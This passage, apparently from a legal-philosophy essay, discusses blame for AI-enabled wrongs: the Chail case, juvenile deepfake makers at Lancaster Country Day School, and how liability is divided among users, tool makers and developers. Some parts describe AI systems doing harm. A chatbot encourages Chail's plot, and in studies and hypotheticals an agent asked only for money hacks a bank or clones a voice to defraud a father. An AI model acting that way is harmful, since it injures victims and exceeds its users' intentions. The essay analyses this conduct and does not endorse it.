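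The maximum sentence for the charge under the Treason Act 1842 was seven years. Hilliard took off four months for Chail's age, remorse and clean record, 14 months for his mental disorder, and a third of the remainder for his guilty plea, leaving 44 months. With the other two charges, the total was nine years, and Chail was to stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough for prison. Hilliard made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. The chatbot helped Chail's case only indirectly, because his belief that he was talking to an angel through the app was part of the evidence that he was psychotic.

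The chatbot also seems to have helped stop him. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered an earlier message telling him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this.

If an undercover officer had written Sarai's replies, an American jury would probably still have found Chail predisposed, since he already had the crossbow. The case would be harder if a chatbot had suggested a killing to someone who had never thought of one. But a healthy adult who acted on the suggestion would still have had a fair opportunity to refuse. He would also have no entrapment defence unless the police were behind the chatbot.

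### AI personas run by the police

Police have run fake booter services that gave people an opportunity to order an attack, but they waited for customers to come to them. Anyone who orders an attack from such a service has given good evidence that he was ready to.

An AI persona would also make it easy to pursue people who aren't ready to commit a crime. Two agencies spent 26 months on Jacobson, but software could write to 10,000 people for just as long, track which appeals each of them ignored, and try others. Suppose 1% of them were already willing to buy stolen bank details, which gives the police 100 people to arrest. If persistence eventually persuades 2% of the other 9,900, the police could arrest another 198, so about two thirds of those arrested would have been unwilling when the messages began.

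Under the objective test, courts would acquit all 298, because the police used methods likely to draw in unwilling people. Under the subjective test, they would acquit only the 198, if juries could identify them. If vigilantes ran the same persona and handed their evidence to the police, none of the 298 would have an entrapment defence. Yaffe would still excuse the 198 if the vigilantes were persistent enough.

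The law therefore doesn't treat temptation alone as an excuse. Police officers, vigilantes and the advertiser of an undressing app can all do wrong by tempting people, and the advertiser may also have to compensate the victims. The customer is still to blame for what he did to the woman in the photograph, because he could have ignored the advertisement. Clara can't even say that somebody tempted her, since the fraud was her own idea.

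## Young people who misuse AI tools

Petra, Hugh and Clara are adults, and some of the excuses that fail for them work better for a 14-year-old. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate may have less self-control and less understanding of the harm than Clara, and his friends may be waiting to see the result.

### Why courts blame the young less

Christopher Simmons was 17 when he told two younger friends that he wanted to murder someone, and that they could "get away with it" because they were minors. He and one of the friends broke into a woman's house in Missouri, tied her up and threw her off a railroad bridge. A court sentenced him to death. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before 18.

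The majority identified three differences between juveniles and adults. Juveniles are more prone to immature and irresponsible behaviour. They are also more vulnerable to bad influences and have less control over their surroundings, so they have a better claim to forgiveness for failing to escape those influences. Because their identity is still forming, even a terrible crime is weak evidence of a permanently depraved character.

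The majority relied partly on "Less Guilty by Reason of Adolescence" (2003), by the psychologist Laurence Steinberg and the law professor Elizabeth Scott. The paper starts from ordinary criminal law, in which an adult deserves less blame if his ability to make decisions was impaired, if someone coerced him, or if the crime was out of character. Steinberg and Scott argued that adolescence resembles a mild form of each. They wanted courts to treat immaturity as a mitigating factor, not as a reason to acquit.

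The Court later extended *Roper* to prison sentences. *Graham v. Florida* (2010) ruled out life imprisonment without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone, and *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) struck down laws that made that sentence automatic for juveniles who had killed someone. These cases concern the harshest punishments in American law, so they don't determine how many months of probation a judge should give a boy who made fake nudes. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote in *Miller* that nothing the Court had said about children applied only to particular crimes.

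Brink (2019), in *The Moral Asymmetry of Juvenile and Adult Offenders*, puts the reasoning into the terms of his fair-opportunity theory. What an offender deserves, *D*, depends on how wrong the act was, *W*, and how responsible he was for it, *R*:

*D* = *W* × *R*

Older adolescents may reason as well as adults, but they have less experience, are worse at picturing the future, act more on impulse and are influenced more by what their friends think. So their *R* is usually lower, though *W* is the same. If making a fake nude of a classmate has a *W* of 10, an adult with an *R* of 1 deserves 10, and a boy with an *R* of 0.5 deserves 5.

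### Yaffe's argument from the vote

In *The Age of Culpability* (2018), Gideon Yaffe argues that children deserve lighter punishment because they have little say over the law, mainly because they can't vote. In his view, immaturity can't justify a rule for all children, since some of them are more mature than some adults. The lack of a vote applies to every child.

Yaffe's short summary, *Gideon Yaffe's "The Age of Culpability"* (2018), explains how voting could affect what an offender deserves. Suppose it would take $10,000 to make an ideal person think that stealing a certain bicycle was worth it. The thief should lose something he values at $10,000, because the prospect of that loss would have made him as unwilling to steal as the ideal person. For crimes, the ideal person is an ideal citizen, who considers only the laws that apply to him. For example, an American deciding whether to steal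 a bicycle in Tacoma would not consider the laws of Japan. Yaffe holds that the laws that apply are those a citizen is entitled to influence by voting and speaking. Children have less influence over these laws, so they deserve less punishment for breaking them.

The two accounts give different results for wrongs that AI makes easy. Suppose one 14-year-old uses an AI tool to make a fake nude of a classmate in a minute because a friend dared him to, and another spends a month making one with editing software. On the developmental account, impulse and peer pressure explain much more of what the first boy did, so he probably deserves a larger reduction. On Yaffe's account they deserve the same reduction, since neither can vote. A level-headed 17-year-old who commits Clara's fraud would get the full reduction from Yaffe and perhaps very little from Brink, who allows exceptions. Yaffe would give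 an impulsive 18-year-old no reduction for age.

Yaffe's account also applies less to moral blame, because his argument is about the force of laws. A boy has a reason not to humiliate a girl he knows whether or not he can vote. So even if Yaffe is right about punishment, the girl may be entitled to resent the boy as much as she would an adult who did the same.

The main difficulty for Yaffe is that we deny children the vote largely because they are immature. A 25-year-old foreign student can't vote in American elections either, but few people would give her a shorter sentence for fraud. It is hard to explain how her case differs from a child's without mentioning immaturity. Brink also concludes that the argument from voting needs support from something like the developmental argument.

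### Whether ease adds anything to youth

Before AI tools, adolescents rarely had the skill or money to commit a serious fraud or fake a convincing photograph, and many would have lost interest before acquiring either. The Markup's *Kids are making deepfakes of each other, and laws aren't keeping up* quotes Rebecca Delfino, a law professor who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). She doubts that so many "revenge porn" offenders were minors five or six years earlier.

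A simple model shows why removing barriers should affect adolescents most. Let *s* be the chance, each evening, that someone who has started on a wrong still wants to go on with it. If the wrong takes *n* evenings, the chance that he finishes is

*s*ⁿ

Suppose an adult with a settled plan has a 95% chance of carrying on through each evening of work, and an adolescent whose enthusiasms pass quickly has a 70% chance. If an offence takes ten evenings, about 60% of the adults finish but only 3% of the adolescents. If an app reduces the work to one evening, 95% of the adults and 70% of the adolescents finish. Adult offences rise by a little over half, while adolescent offences become about 25 times as common.

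None of this gives an individual boy a second excuse. His *s* is low because he is impulsive and easily distracted, and courts already reduce his punishment because he is immature. Reducing it again because the tool was easy to use would count the same fact twice. Ease can still affect how far the excuse of youth applies. A boy can plausibly blame impulse for something he did within a minute, but not for a month of misuse.

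Ease of use matters more for adults' responsibilities. Parents and legislators have long protected impulsive adolescents by keeping dangerous things out of reach, with minimum driving ages and locked drinks cabinets. A company that puts an undressing feature within reach of 14-year-olds removes that protection. Courts made the same point in the old cases about children injured on unlocked railway turntables.

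### Lancaster Country Day School

The best-documented case happened at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania. Two 14-year-old boys used an AI app to make girls look naked in pictures from yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and video calls. They exchanged the results in a private chat room on Discord. The Lancaster County District Attorney's Office counted 347 images and videos of 60 people, of whom 59 were under 18 and 48 were students at the school.

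Other figures differ slightly. Scolforo (2026), in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*, reports about 350 images of at least 59 girls and other victims not yet identified. WHYY's *Pa. teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes* (2026) gives 59 images, probably a mix-up with the 59 criminal counts.

In November 2023 one of the boys sent an image to a different chat room, apparently by mistake. A student who saw it deleted it and removed him from the room. The school received an anonymous tip through Safe2Say Something, a reporting line run by the state attorney general, but according to the district attorney the school did not tell the police. The boys kept making images until May 2024, when a parent told the police. If they worked at a steady rate from November, they made about a dozen images a week.

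Prosecutors charged both boys in December 2024. In March 2026, when they were 16, they admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, as well as conspiracy and a misdemeanour. Juvenile hearings in Pennsylvania are usually private, but these were open because the charges would have been felonies for an adult. More than 100 students and parents attended the disposition, the juvenile equivalent of sentencing, on 25 March.

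Several girls described having to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives. One told the judge that the boys had "destroyed my innocence". Another said that she needed trauma therapy just to walk around her neighbourhood. A third was furious that one of the boys had comforted girls about the images before they knew he had helped to make them. According to The American Bazaar, prosecutors asked for harsher penalties, including detention.

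Judge Leonard Brown instead gave each boy six months of probation and 60 hours of community service, and ordered them to stay away from the victims. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation* adds that they must pay $12,000 towards the victims' counselling, but does not specify whether each boy owes that sum or they share it. That comes to $200 for each of the 60 victims, or $400 if both boys pay in full. If the boys stay out of trouble, the court can erase the case from their records after two years. Brown said that adults would probably have gone to state prison, and that he had not heard either boy apologise or take responsibility.

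The boys' youth explains nearly all of the difference between probation and state prison. But impulsiveness explains only part of what they did. The app made users wait before altering more pictures, which one boy called a "cooling off" period, and the two of them opened extra email accounts to avoid the wait. The delay was probably there to ration free use, but it gave them time to reconsider. They also continued for six months after other students had seen one of the images.

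Peer influence explains more of what the boys did. Each boy's only audience was the other, and their messages showed that they altered the pictures for both of them to "enjoy". The Supreme Court's point about unformed character also applies, because what someone does at 14 is a poor guide to what he will be like at 30. That is a good reason to let a court erase the record later, but it has little to do with how hard it was for the boys to stop in the winter of 2023.

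The victims' families are also suing. *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* (Varona, 2026) reported the original federal suit on 15 June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), 13 students and 18 parents filed a second amended complaint on 23 November. They accuse the school of negligence and of "deliberate indifference" to sexual harassment, which would violate Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. They also allege that the school's investigation consisted of little more than interviewing the accused boy, who denied everything, and that an administrator later told parents "boys will be boys".

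The complaint is also against the two boys, their parents and ten unidentified AI companies. The families believe the companies failed to check users' ages or moderate what their tools produced, and hope to identify them as the case proceeds.

The school has denied breaking any legal duty. WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the school argues the tip had already gone to the attorney general's office, and that this office counts as law enforcement and could have referred the tip to the local police. The school also says it sent that office the findings of its own investigation in December 2023. The district attorney had earlier decided not to charge anyone at the school, because the state's definition of child abuse didn't cover harm by one child to another. That decision covered only criminal charges, and no court has ruled on the families' allegations.

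### How other places have responded

Boys in other schools have done similar things and faced very different charges.

| Place and year | Accused | People shown in the images | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania, 2023–24 | Two boys, 14 | 60 | Each admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children |
| Miami, Florida, 2023 | Two boys, 13 and 14 | Classmates aged 12 and 13 | Felony |
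| Council Rock, Pennsylvania, 2025 | Two boys | 11 | Unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor |
| Louisiana, 2025 | One boy | Eight students and two adults | Ten counts of unlawful dissemination of AI images |
| Radnor, Pennsylvania, 2025 | One boy | Five girls | Harassment |

Wired reported in March 2024 that the Miami arrests in December 2023 were apparently the first in the United States over AI-made nudes. A 2022 Florida law made it a crime to share sexual images altered to show a real person without that person's consent.

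The difference between the Council Rock and Radnor cases seems to have depended more on evidence than on blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) reports that police in Council Rock obtained the images from Snapchat by subpoena and discovered that a second boy was involved. In Radnor, the boy admitted making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis, but the girls' parents think that was only part of the truth. He had deleted the app, the police told parents they had not subpoenaed anyone, and nobody has recovered the videos.

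The Radnor case also shows that these tools aren't always cheap. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* reports that the boy told friends he had spent $250 on a subscription to an app from Apple's App Store and that it was "worth every penny". The bill caught his parents' attention, and they took his phone away, though he had apparently admitted only to the spending. The price didn't stop him, but it made him easier to notice, which a free app wouldn't have done. A friend warned him about what his parents would do if they knew the rest, which suggests that the boys understood it was seriously wrong.

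In the Louisiana case, a girl hit the boy on a school bus because, she said, he had made and shared a fake nude of her. The Friar's Lantern, a student newspaper, reports that her school expelled her.

The Markup reports that Louisiana requires at least five years in jail for some sexual deepfakes of minors, whatever the offender's age. It is less clear how this would work in a juvenile court, where judges order a disposition instead of an adult sentence. If a court did apply the minimum to a 13-year-old, it would treat his *R* as equal to an adult's, which neither Brink nor Yaffe could accept. The minimum might also result in no punishment at all. Lindsay Hawthorne, of the anti-abuse organisation Enough Abuse, expects most prosecutors who have to choose between an adult penalty and dropping the case to drop it.

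Other states are more lenient. South Carolina sends minors with no related record to family court and recommends counselling, and Massachusetts directs adolescents who break its deepfake law to an education programme. Florida passed a law in 2025 that makes a first offence of harassing someone with intimate images a misdemeanour and a repeat offence a felony. These laws take into account how much a young offender understood and whether he learned from being caught, both of which are relevant to how responsible he is.

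### What surveys show

Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in late 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and about 13% knew someone it had happened to. About 2% admitted making one of somebody else. People are probably less willing to admit making such images than to report being a victim, but both figures could still be accurate because one person can make images of many others. The two Lancaster boys had 60 victims between them.

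A separate 2024 survey of students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, found that 15% knew of AI-made explicit images of a classmate. Several students can know about the same image, so this doesn't mean 15% of students have been victims. The students also said that girls were much more likely to be depicted.

In Thorn's survey, 84% of respondents recognised that deepfake nudes harm the person in them. Those who doubted it often gave the reason that the images aren't real. So most adolescents can't plausibly claim they didn't know about the harm, although a minority may sincerely make the same mistake as Owen, who thought his fake arrest call was only a joke.

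The surveys provide much less information about motives. Two per cent of 1,200 is about 24 people, too few to divide into those who wanted sexual pictures, revenge or a laugh from their friends. A student at a discussion in Pennsylvania, reported in WHYY's *'Real world consequences'*, described the makers of fake images as people "trying to be funny". The Lancaster boys' private messages suggest a sexual motive. A boy who wants to amuse his friends may not think about the girl, but one who hides hundreds of pictures for months has a harder time claiming that he never thought about her.

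### The victims' objection

The age of the person who made the pictures changes very little for the girls in them. Heather Adams, the Lancaster district attorney, said the method was new but the impact was the same as in any case of child exploitation. The Star's *Student in US who experienced 'deepest violation' from AI nudes speaks out* (2024) includes an interview with a girl who had been friends with one of the boys for years. He kept texting her and visiting her house while the police suspected only the other boy. "It just feels like he didn't value me at all," she said. She hoped that both boys would get therapy, but she thought the consequences should last as long for them as for the victims, who would live with the images for the rest of their lives.

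She objects to both the harm and the attitude toward her behind it. Immaturity is a fairly good excuse for giving in to an urge, but a worse one for visiting a friend's house for months while hiding what you have done to her.

The usual reply is that harm and blame are different, so the same harm can call for a lighter punishment when the offender is 14. That is correct, but a victim doesn't see how the court arrived at the punishment. In the earlier example, an adult deserved 10 and a boy 5. A girl who hears only that the boy got 5 may reasonably conclude that the court thought the wrong itself was half as bad as an adult's. A judge can avoid this by saying how serious the wrong was before explaining the reduction for age. Brown did something similar when he told the boys that adults would probably have gone to prison.

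Acknowledgement matters a great deal to victims, and it doesn't require a severe sentence. Kristen Zaleski, a counsellor at the University of Southern California who treats victims of AI-made nudes, told the same reporters that the most successful treatment is validation, which includes helping victims see that they weren't at fault. When most of the upper school at Lancaster Country Day walked out in November 2024, nobody had yet charged the boys. The students chanted "Hear us. See us. Acknowledge us", and their complaint was against the school.

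Parents in Radnor were angry for similar reasons. The district had announced that the boy's app made classmates "appear to move and dance", and that police had seen no evidence of anything inappropriate. A week later, police said they had charged a juvenile with harassment after investigating possible sexualised images. One girl rang her mother in tears after an interview at school because she thought the staff didn't believe her. In *Mom, they think I'm lying* (O'Halloran, 2026), a parent says the families want changes to the system, not retribution.

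Some victims would not be satisfied with that. 2 News' *AI Deepfake Images Pennsylvania School* (2026) reports that many people at the Lancaster hearing wanted the toughest sentence available. They had some reason to find the outcome inadequate even as an acknowledgement, since neither boy apologised in court and $200 pays for one or two counselling sessions. But longer probation or detention would not have paid for more counselling.

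Victims can get compensation from a civil court, where the boys' age and the length of their probation need not limit the amount. The Lancaster families are asking for at least $150,000 in damages from each defendant who broke the federal laws they cite. If they win, they could receive far more than $200 each without any change to the boys' punishment.

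## Dividing responsibility among users, tool makers and model developers

The Lancaster families are suing two boys, their parents, a school and ten AI companies over the same images. Each defendant may owe only a small portion of the money, but having many defendants doesn't make any of them less to blame.

### Why blame has no fixed total

In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), Michael Zimmerman warned that talk of sharing responsibility suggests there is a fixed amount of it, so that each person's portion shrinks as more people join in. He denied that this ever happens. Hugh and his mimic both wanted the father's money, and each knew what the other was going to do, but Hugh is as much to blame as if he had done the voice himself. If it turned out that somebody had drugged the mimic, who had no idea what he was saying, Hugh wouldn't become twice as blameworthy.

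Compensation does have a fixed total. The father lost $10,000, and once he has it back, nobody owes him that money any more, so any amount Hugh pays him reduces what the mimic has to pay.

Punishing the people who misused Grok doesn't clear xAI, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided among the parties. Clara can't reduce her blame by pointing out that the tool maker could have stopped her, and a company can't excuse itself by listing the other companies involved. If five firms each knowingly skip the same safety check, each is responsible for its own decision to skip it.

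Some arguments for shifting blame still hold because they are about what one party did to another. If a model developer falsely assures a tool maker that its model refuses to copy a voice without the owner's recorded consent, the tool maker is less to blame for having no check of its own, because it had reason to think the model already had one.

Philosophers also disagree about people who each supply only part of a cause. Suppose two vandals, neither aware of the other, each saw halfway through the same beam of a footbridge, and it collapses. Some would say that each is less responsible for the collapse than a vandal who sawed right through, while Zimmerman would say they are just as responsible. Even if he is wrong, any reduction in the first vandal's responsibility doesn't depend on the second's guilt, because the first would be responsible to the same degree if rot had weakened the other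 half of the beam.

The law often treats a later person's free choice as breaking the link between an earlier person and the harm. The philosopher Blomberg thinks this is a mistake about blame. In his example, Stringer tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, predicting that Omar will take revenge. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer responsible for the killing, but he argues that Stringer can be just as blameworthy for it as he would be without Omar's intervening choice. Unlike Stringer, who wanted a death, Clara's tool maker didn't want the father robbed. If it deserves less blame than Clara, that is the reason, not her free choice.

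### What each party intended, knew and could prevent

*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) argues that users, companies, institutions and whole societies all bear responsibility for what AI models produce. It adds that sharing responsibility doesn't dilute anyone's, and that each party's responsibility depends on the kind of influence it has. The table applies that idea to the telephone fraud, assuming that both companies are ordinary businesses that don't want customers like Clara.

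| | Clara | Tool maker | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | To rob the father | To sell copies of voices | To license a voice model |
| Knew | The whole plan | Her account, her upload and any complaints | What the model can do and which companies use it |
| Could foresee | This family's loss | That some customers would defraud families | That some apps would have weak checks |
| Could have prevented it by | Not ringing | Checking permission, closing accounts | Training the model differently, setting terms, cutting off careless apps |

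Clara deserves much more blame than either company because she acted intentionally. It is less clear which company deserves more, because each sees things that the other doesn't. The tool maker can notice an account that clones 40 voices in a week and never produces an audiobook. The developer probably can't, but it may be better placed to notice a bad tool maker. If the developer receives 300 complaints about one app and renews the contract anyway, it may deserve more blame than a tool maker that is new to the business and badly run.

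*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) also lists chip designers, cloud computing providers and data suppliers among the actors a law might target. These companies usually know even less about any particular fraud.

The tool maker and the developer can agree in their contract which of them will pay if something goes wrong, though this may not settle the matter if one of them can't afford to pay. But the contract doesn't bind the father, who never signed it, and it doesn't change how much blame either company deserves.

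### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Some economists and lawyers think liability shouldn't depend on blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on the party who could have avoided it most cheaply, now usually called the cheapest cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody wastes money on more expensive ways to prevent the same accident.

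Suppose that frauds committed with Clara's app cost families $10 million a year, and three precautions are available. The figures are invented.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses it would prevent by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Families agree on a code word for emergencies | $25 million | $9 million |
| The tool maker has the voice's owner read out a random sentence | $1 million | $8 million |
| The developer hides a marker in the audio that telephone companies can detect | $3 million | $4 million |

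The tool maker is the cheapest cost avoider. Once it adds its check, only $2 million of losses remain. If the developer's marker still stopped 40% of those, it would save $800,000 but cost $3 million. Without the tool maker's check, the marker would be worth its cost. So a company's obligations can depend on what the others do, even though blame has no fixed total. A developer can reasonably leave out the marker if it knows its customers run proper checks, but it has a much weaker excuse if it knows they don't.

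Clara could have avoided the harm for free by not making the call. But the threat of damages won't deter someone who has no money and doesn't expect to be caught. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, therefore looks for the cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider. For physical injuries, such as those from self-driving cars, he concludes that this is the AI company and that it should pay regardless of fault. His argument relies partly on consumers' cognitive biases, which don't explain what Clara did. But a fraudster with no assets is at least as hard to deter with damages as a biased consumer, though the threat of prison may still work.

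Judges rarely have figures like the ones in the table. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, suggested that judges instead ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. A judge would then need to know only that the tool maker could have tested its check and measured how many honest customers the check put off.

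AI providers aren't always the right party to hold responsible for misuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that they can prevent their users' securities violations at the lowest cost. This is plausible, because whether a trade is illegal often depends on what the trader knows, which the provider can't see. A request to undress the woman in a photograph is different, because the request itself usually contains all the information the provider needs to refuse.

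Liability prevents harm only if it changes what people do. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) found that making the operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor those systems. Liability may discourage model developers from looking for risks, because a company that expects to pay for the risks it knew about has a reason not to find out about them. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the fact "in certain respects perverse" when it is the only safeguard, since society relies heavily on the leading developers to discover the risks of their own models. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is more hopeful. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview that covers voice cloning, he argues that liability law can adapt without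 new legislation and that companies will owe more as the dangers they create increase.

### Models on a company's servers and models anyone can download

How much misuse a developer can prevent depends heavily on how it distributes its model. A developer that runs its model on its own servers, as xAI does, can refuse requests and fix a weakness soon after someone finds it. Others, such as Stability AI, lose that control because they publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

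Suppose two developers learn that fraudsters are using their voice models. The one that runs its model on its own servers can cut the fraudsters off and deserves blame if it doesn't. The one that published its model's weights can only warn people and improve its next model, so its blame depends mostly on what it did before the release. That includes whether it tested how the model could be misused, and whether it released the model in stages or left out abilities that honest users would hardly miss. Training the model to refuse bad requests helps less in this case, because people who have the weights can train it further until it stops refusing.

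Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. Researchers can examine the model, a hospital can use it without sending patients' data to another company, and small firms don't have to depend on a large one. Developers can argue that somebody else would have published a similar model anyway. This argument is stronger when equally good voice models are already available, because one more may add little harm.

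Downloadable models make the tool maker more important. An app company that runs published weights on its own servers is the last company that can refuse a request, so it can't plausibly excuse misuse by saying the model allowed it. If Clara had run the model on her own laptop, there would have been no tool maker, and the developer would have been the only company to blame or sue.

### Choosing the wrong and choosing only the goal

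Clara chose the fraud, the victim and the words. Suppose instead that Dean tells an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out a series of steps, to get him $10,000 by Friday. The agent clones the daughter's voice and calls the father.

In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories, a user called Henry Brown either specified the crime, as Clara did, or only asked for money, as Dean did. In another story the AI set its own goal, and in a further study the developer had been careless. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

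| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack a bank | 86.7 | 47.4 | Not mentioned |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | Not mentioned |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 | Not mentioned |
| The user tells the AI to hack, and the developer had released it despite tests showing the danger | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
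| The user asks for money, the AI chooses hacking, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

The result in the third row is the strangest. Participants blamed Henry as much as the user who had demanded quick money, even though Henry had only told the AI about his political ideas and his hope of funding a campaign. Some participants may have thought that any human in the story must be partly at fault.

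Adding a careless developer did not significantly change the blame for a user who had asked for hacking. The user who had only asked for money was blamed about 13 points less, although in this version he had also gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. This drop only just reached statistical significance, and it comes from comparing separate studies with different participants. Both developers had done something wrong, so the results don't show how people would judge a careful one.

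Participants blamed the developer about equally whether it had ignored its test results or failed to test properly. One worry about liability is that a developer may fare better in court if it avoids testing its model, but not knowing the results did little to reduce blame from these participants.

A further study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2, even though participants could rate each party independently. Blame for a user who had asked for hacking did not fall. People seem to treat blame as a fixed total after all, at least when the user's guilt is unclear. Taking orders from the AI did not reduce a user's blame either. When the AI told Henry to hack the bank and he did it himself, participants rated his blame at 87.1.

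How much Dean is to blame depends on what he could foresee. If he gave the agent a voice-cloning account, a deadline and no limits, he risked other people's savings. If he asked an ordinary assistant for ideas about earning extra money, he had little reason to expect a crime. Dean may also have kept the goal vague to avoid knowing, like the participants in the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues who turned a dial towards profit. In that case his ignorance hardly excuses him.

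The developer's responsibility grows as the user's instructions get vaguer, because the choice of method then depends more on how the developer trained the agent and what the developer allowed it to do. This doesn't require a new theory of liability, since we already have rules for employees who choose a criminal way to meet a sales target. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI is less disruptive to existing law than many scholars assume.

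### Who pays when the user has no money

A court that orders compensation has to divide a fixed sum, and in the United States the result depends heavily on which state's rule applies. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 5% of the fault to her, 25% to the tool maker, 10% to the model developer and 60% to the user, who has no money.

Most states subtract the victim's own share of the fault, so she is entitled to $95,000. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only for its own percentage. The tool maker pays $25,000 and the developer $10,000, so she recovers $35,000 and the user's $60,000 goes unpaid.

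Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect the whole $95,000 from any defendant at fault, including the developer, whose share is 10%. A defendant who has paid more than its share can then claim the excess from the others. If the companies divide the user's unpaid share in proportion to their own fault, the tool maker pays $67,857 and the developer $27,143. A California court divided an insolvent defendant's share this way in 1983, raising shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

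Between these two rules there are several compromises.

| Rule | Tool maker pays | Developer pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $25,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $67,857 | $27,143 | $95,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $25,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Several liability, but everyone at fault, including the victim, absorbs part of the user's unpaid share | $62,500 | $25,000 | $87,500 |
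| Contributory negligence, which bars any victim who is partly at fault | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last rule survives in only a few states and applies to claims for carelessness, so being too trusting couldn't defeat the victim's claim against the fraudster.

Making a developer with 10% of the fault cover a criminal user's 60% doesn't mean the developer is more to blame than the jury found. Companies object to this, and they would be right if the money were a measure of blame. But if the user can't pay, someone else has to bear that share, and the alternative is to leave it with a victim who has 5% of the fault.

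Several liability also weakens the incentive to take precautions. Suppose a safety check would cost the two companies $50,000 and prevent one such loss of $100,000. The check is worth having, but if the companies pay only $35,000 of the loss between them, they save money by leaving it out, whereas they will add it if they owe $95,000. The drawback of this stronger incentive is that a small company may go bankrupt over a fraud in which it played a minor part, or withdraw a useful product because it can't get insurance.

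Deliberate wrongs make the case for joint liability stronger. A jury will put most of the fault on a user who meant to do harm, so under several liability a company would pay less the worse its customer behaved. Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) avoids this result. It requires anyone liable for failing to protect a victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong to cover the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. If the tool maker was at fault for failing to guard against this kind of fraud, it would owe the victim $85,000.

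### When jurors blame the AI

These calculations assume that the jury divides fault among parties who can pay. An AI system can't, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when jurors blame it anyway. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories about a $100,000 loss.

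One story resembles Clara's fraud. A fan clones an influencer's voice to make recordings in which she cries that kidnappers have taken her, then shares them on a forum. A stranger plays one to her husband, who sends $100,000 without calling her to check. The police never find the stranger, so the couple sue the fan and the AI company, although there is no evidence that the company's tool made the recording the stranger used. The other three stories are about a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. In all four, the people on trial caused the harm without meaning to.

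The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Jurors gave the AI some of the fault more often when the company's system had contributed to the harm (40% of verdicts on the manuscript and 37% on the deleted data) than in the fake kidnapping (16%) or the weight-loss plan (10%).

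The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 (73%) of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the company did not take over all of the AI's share. Some of that share went to the user but not the victim in 31 verdicts, to the victim but not the user in 23, and to both in 17.

Three jurors in the manuscript story divided the fault differently once the AI was removed. An editor had uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, the company trained the chatbot on it, other users extracted long passages, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. All three jurors first gave the author 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, one juror moved its entire 15% to the company. Another kept the other three shares in roughly the same proportions, giving the author 12%, the company 47% and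 the editor 41%. The last gave the author 25%, the company 30% and the editor 45%. If that juror decided the case, the author's compensation would fall from $90,000 to $75,000, even though his conduct was the same.

The 73% counts both of the last two jurors, but the middle one only raised everyone's share in proportion. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this scaling, blame still moved towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. Which figure matters depends on whether the company should take on the AI's whole share. There is a good argument that it should, because an AI's "fault" is usually a fault in how somebody designed or ran it. Courts already do something similar with employees. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and her employer 45%, and the court added the two. The total of 64% put the employer above the 60% threshold at which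 that state makes a defendant liable for all the damages.

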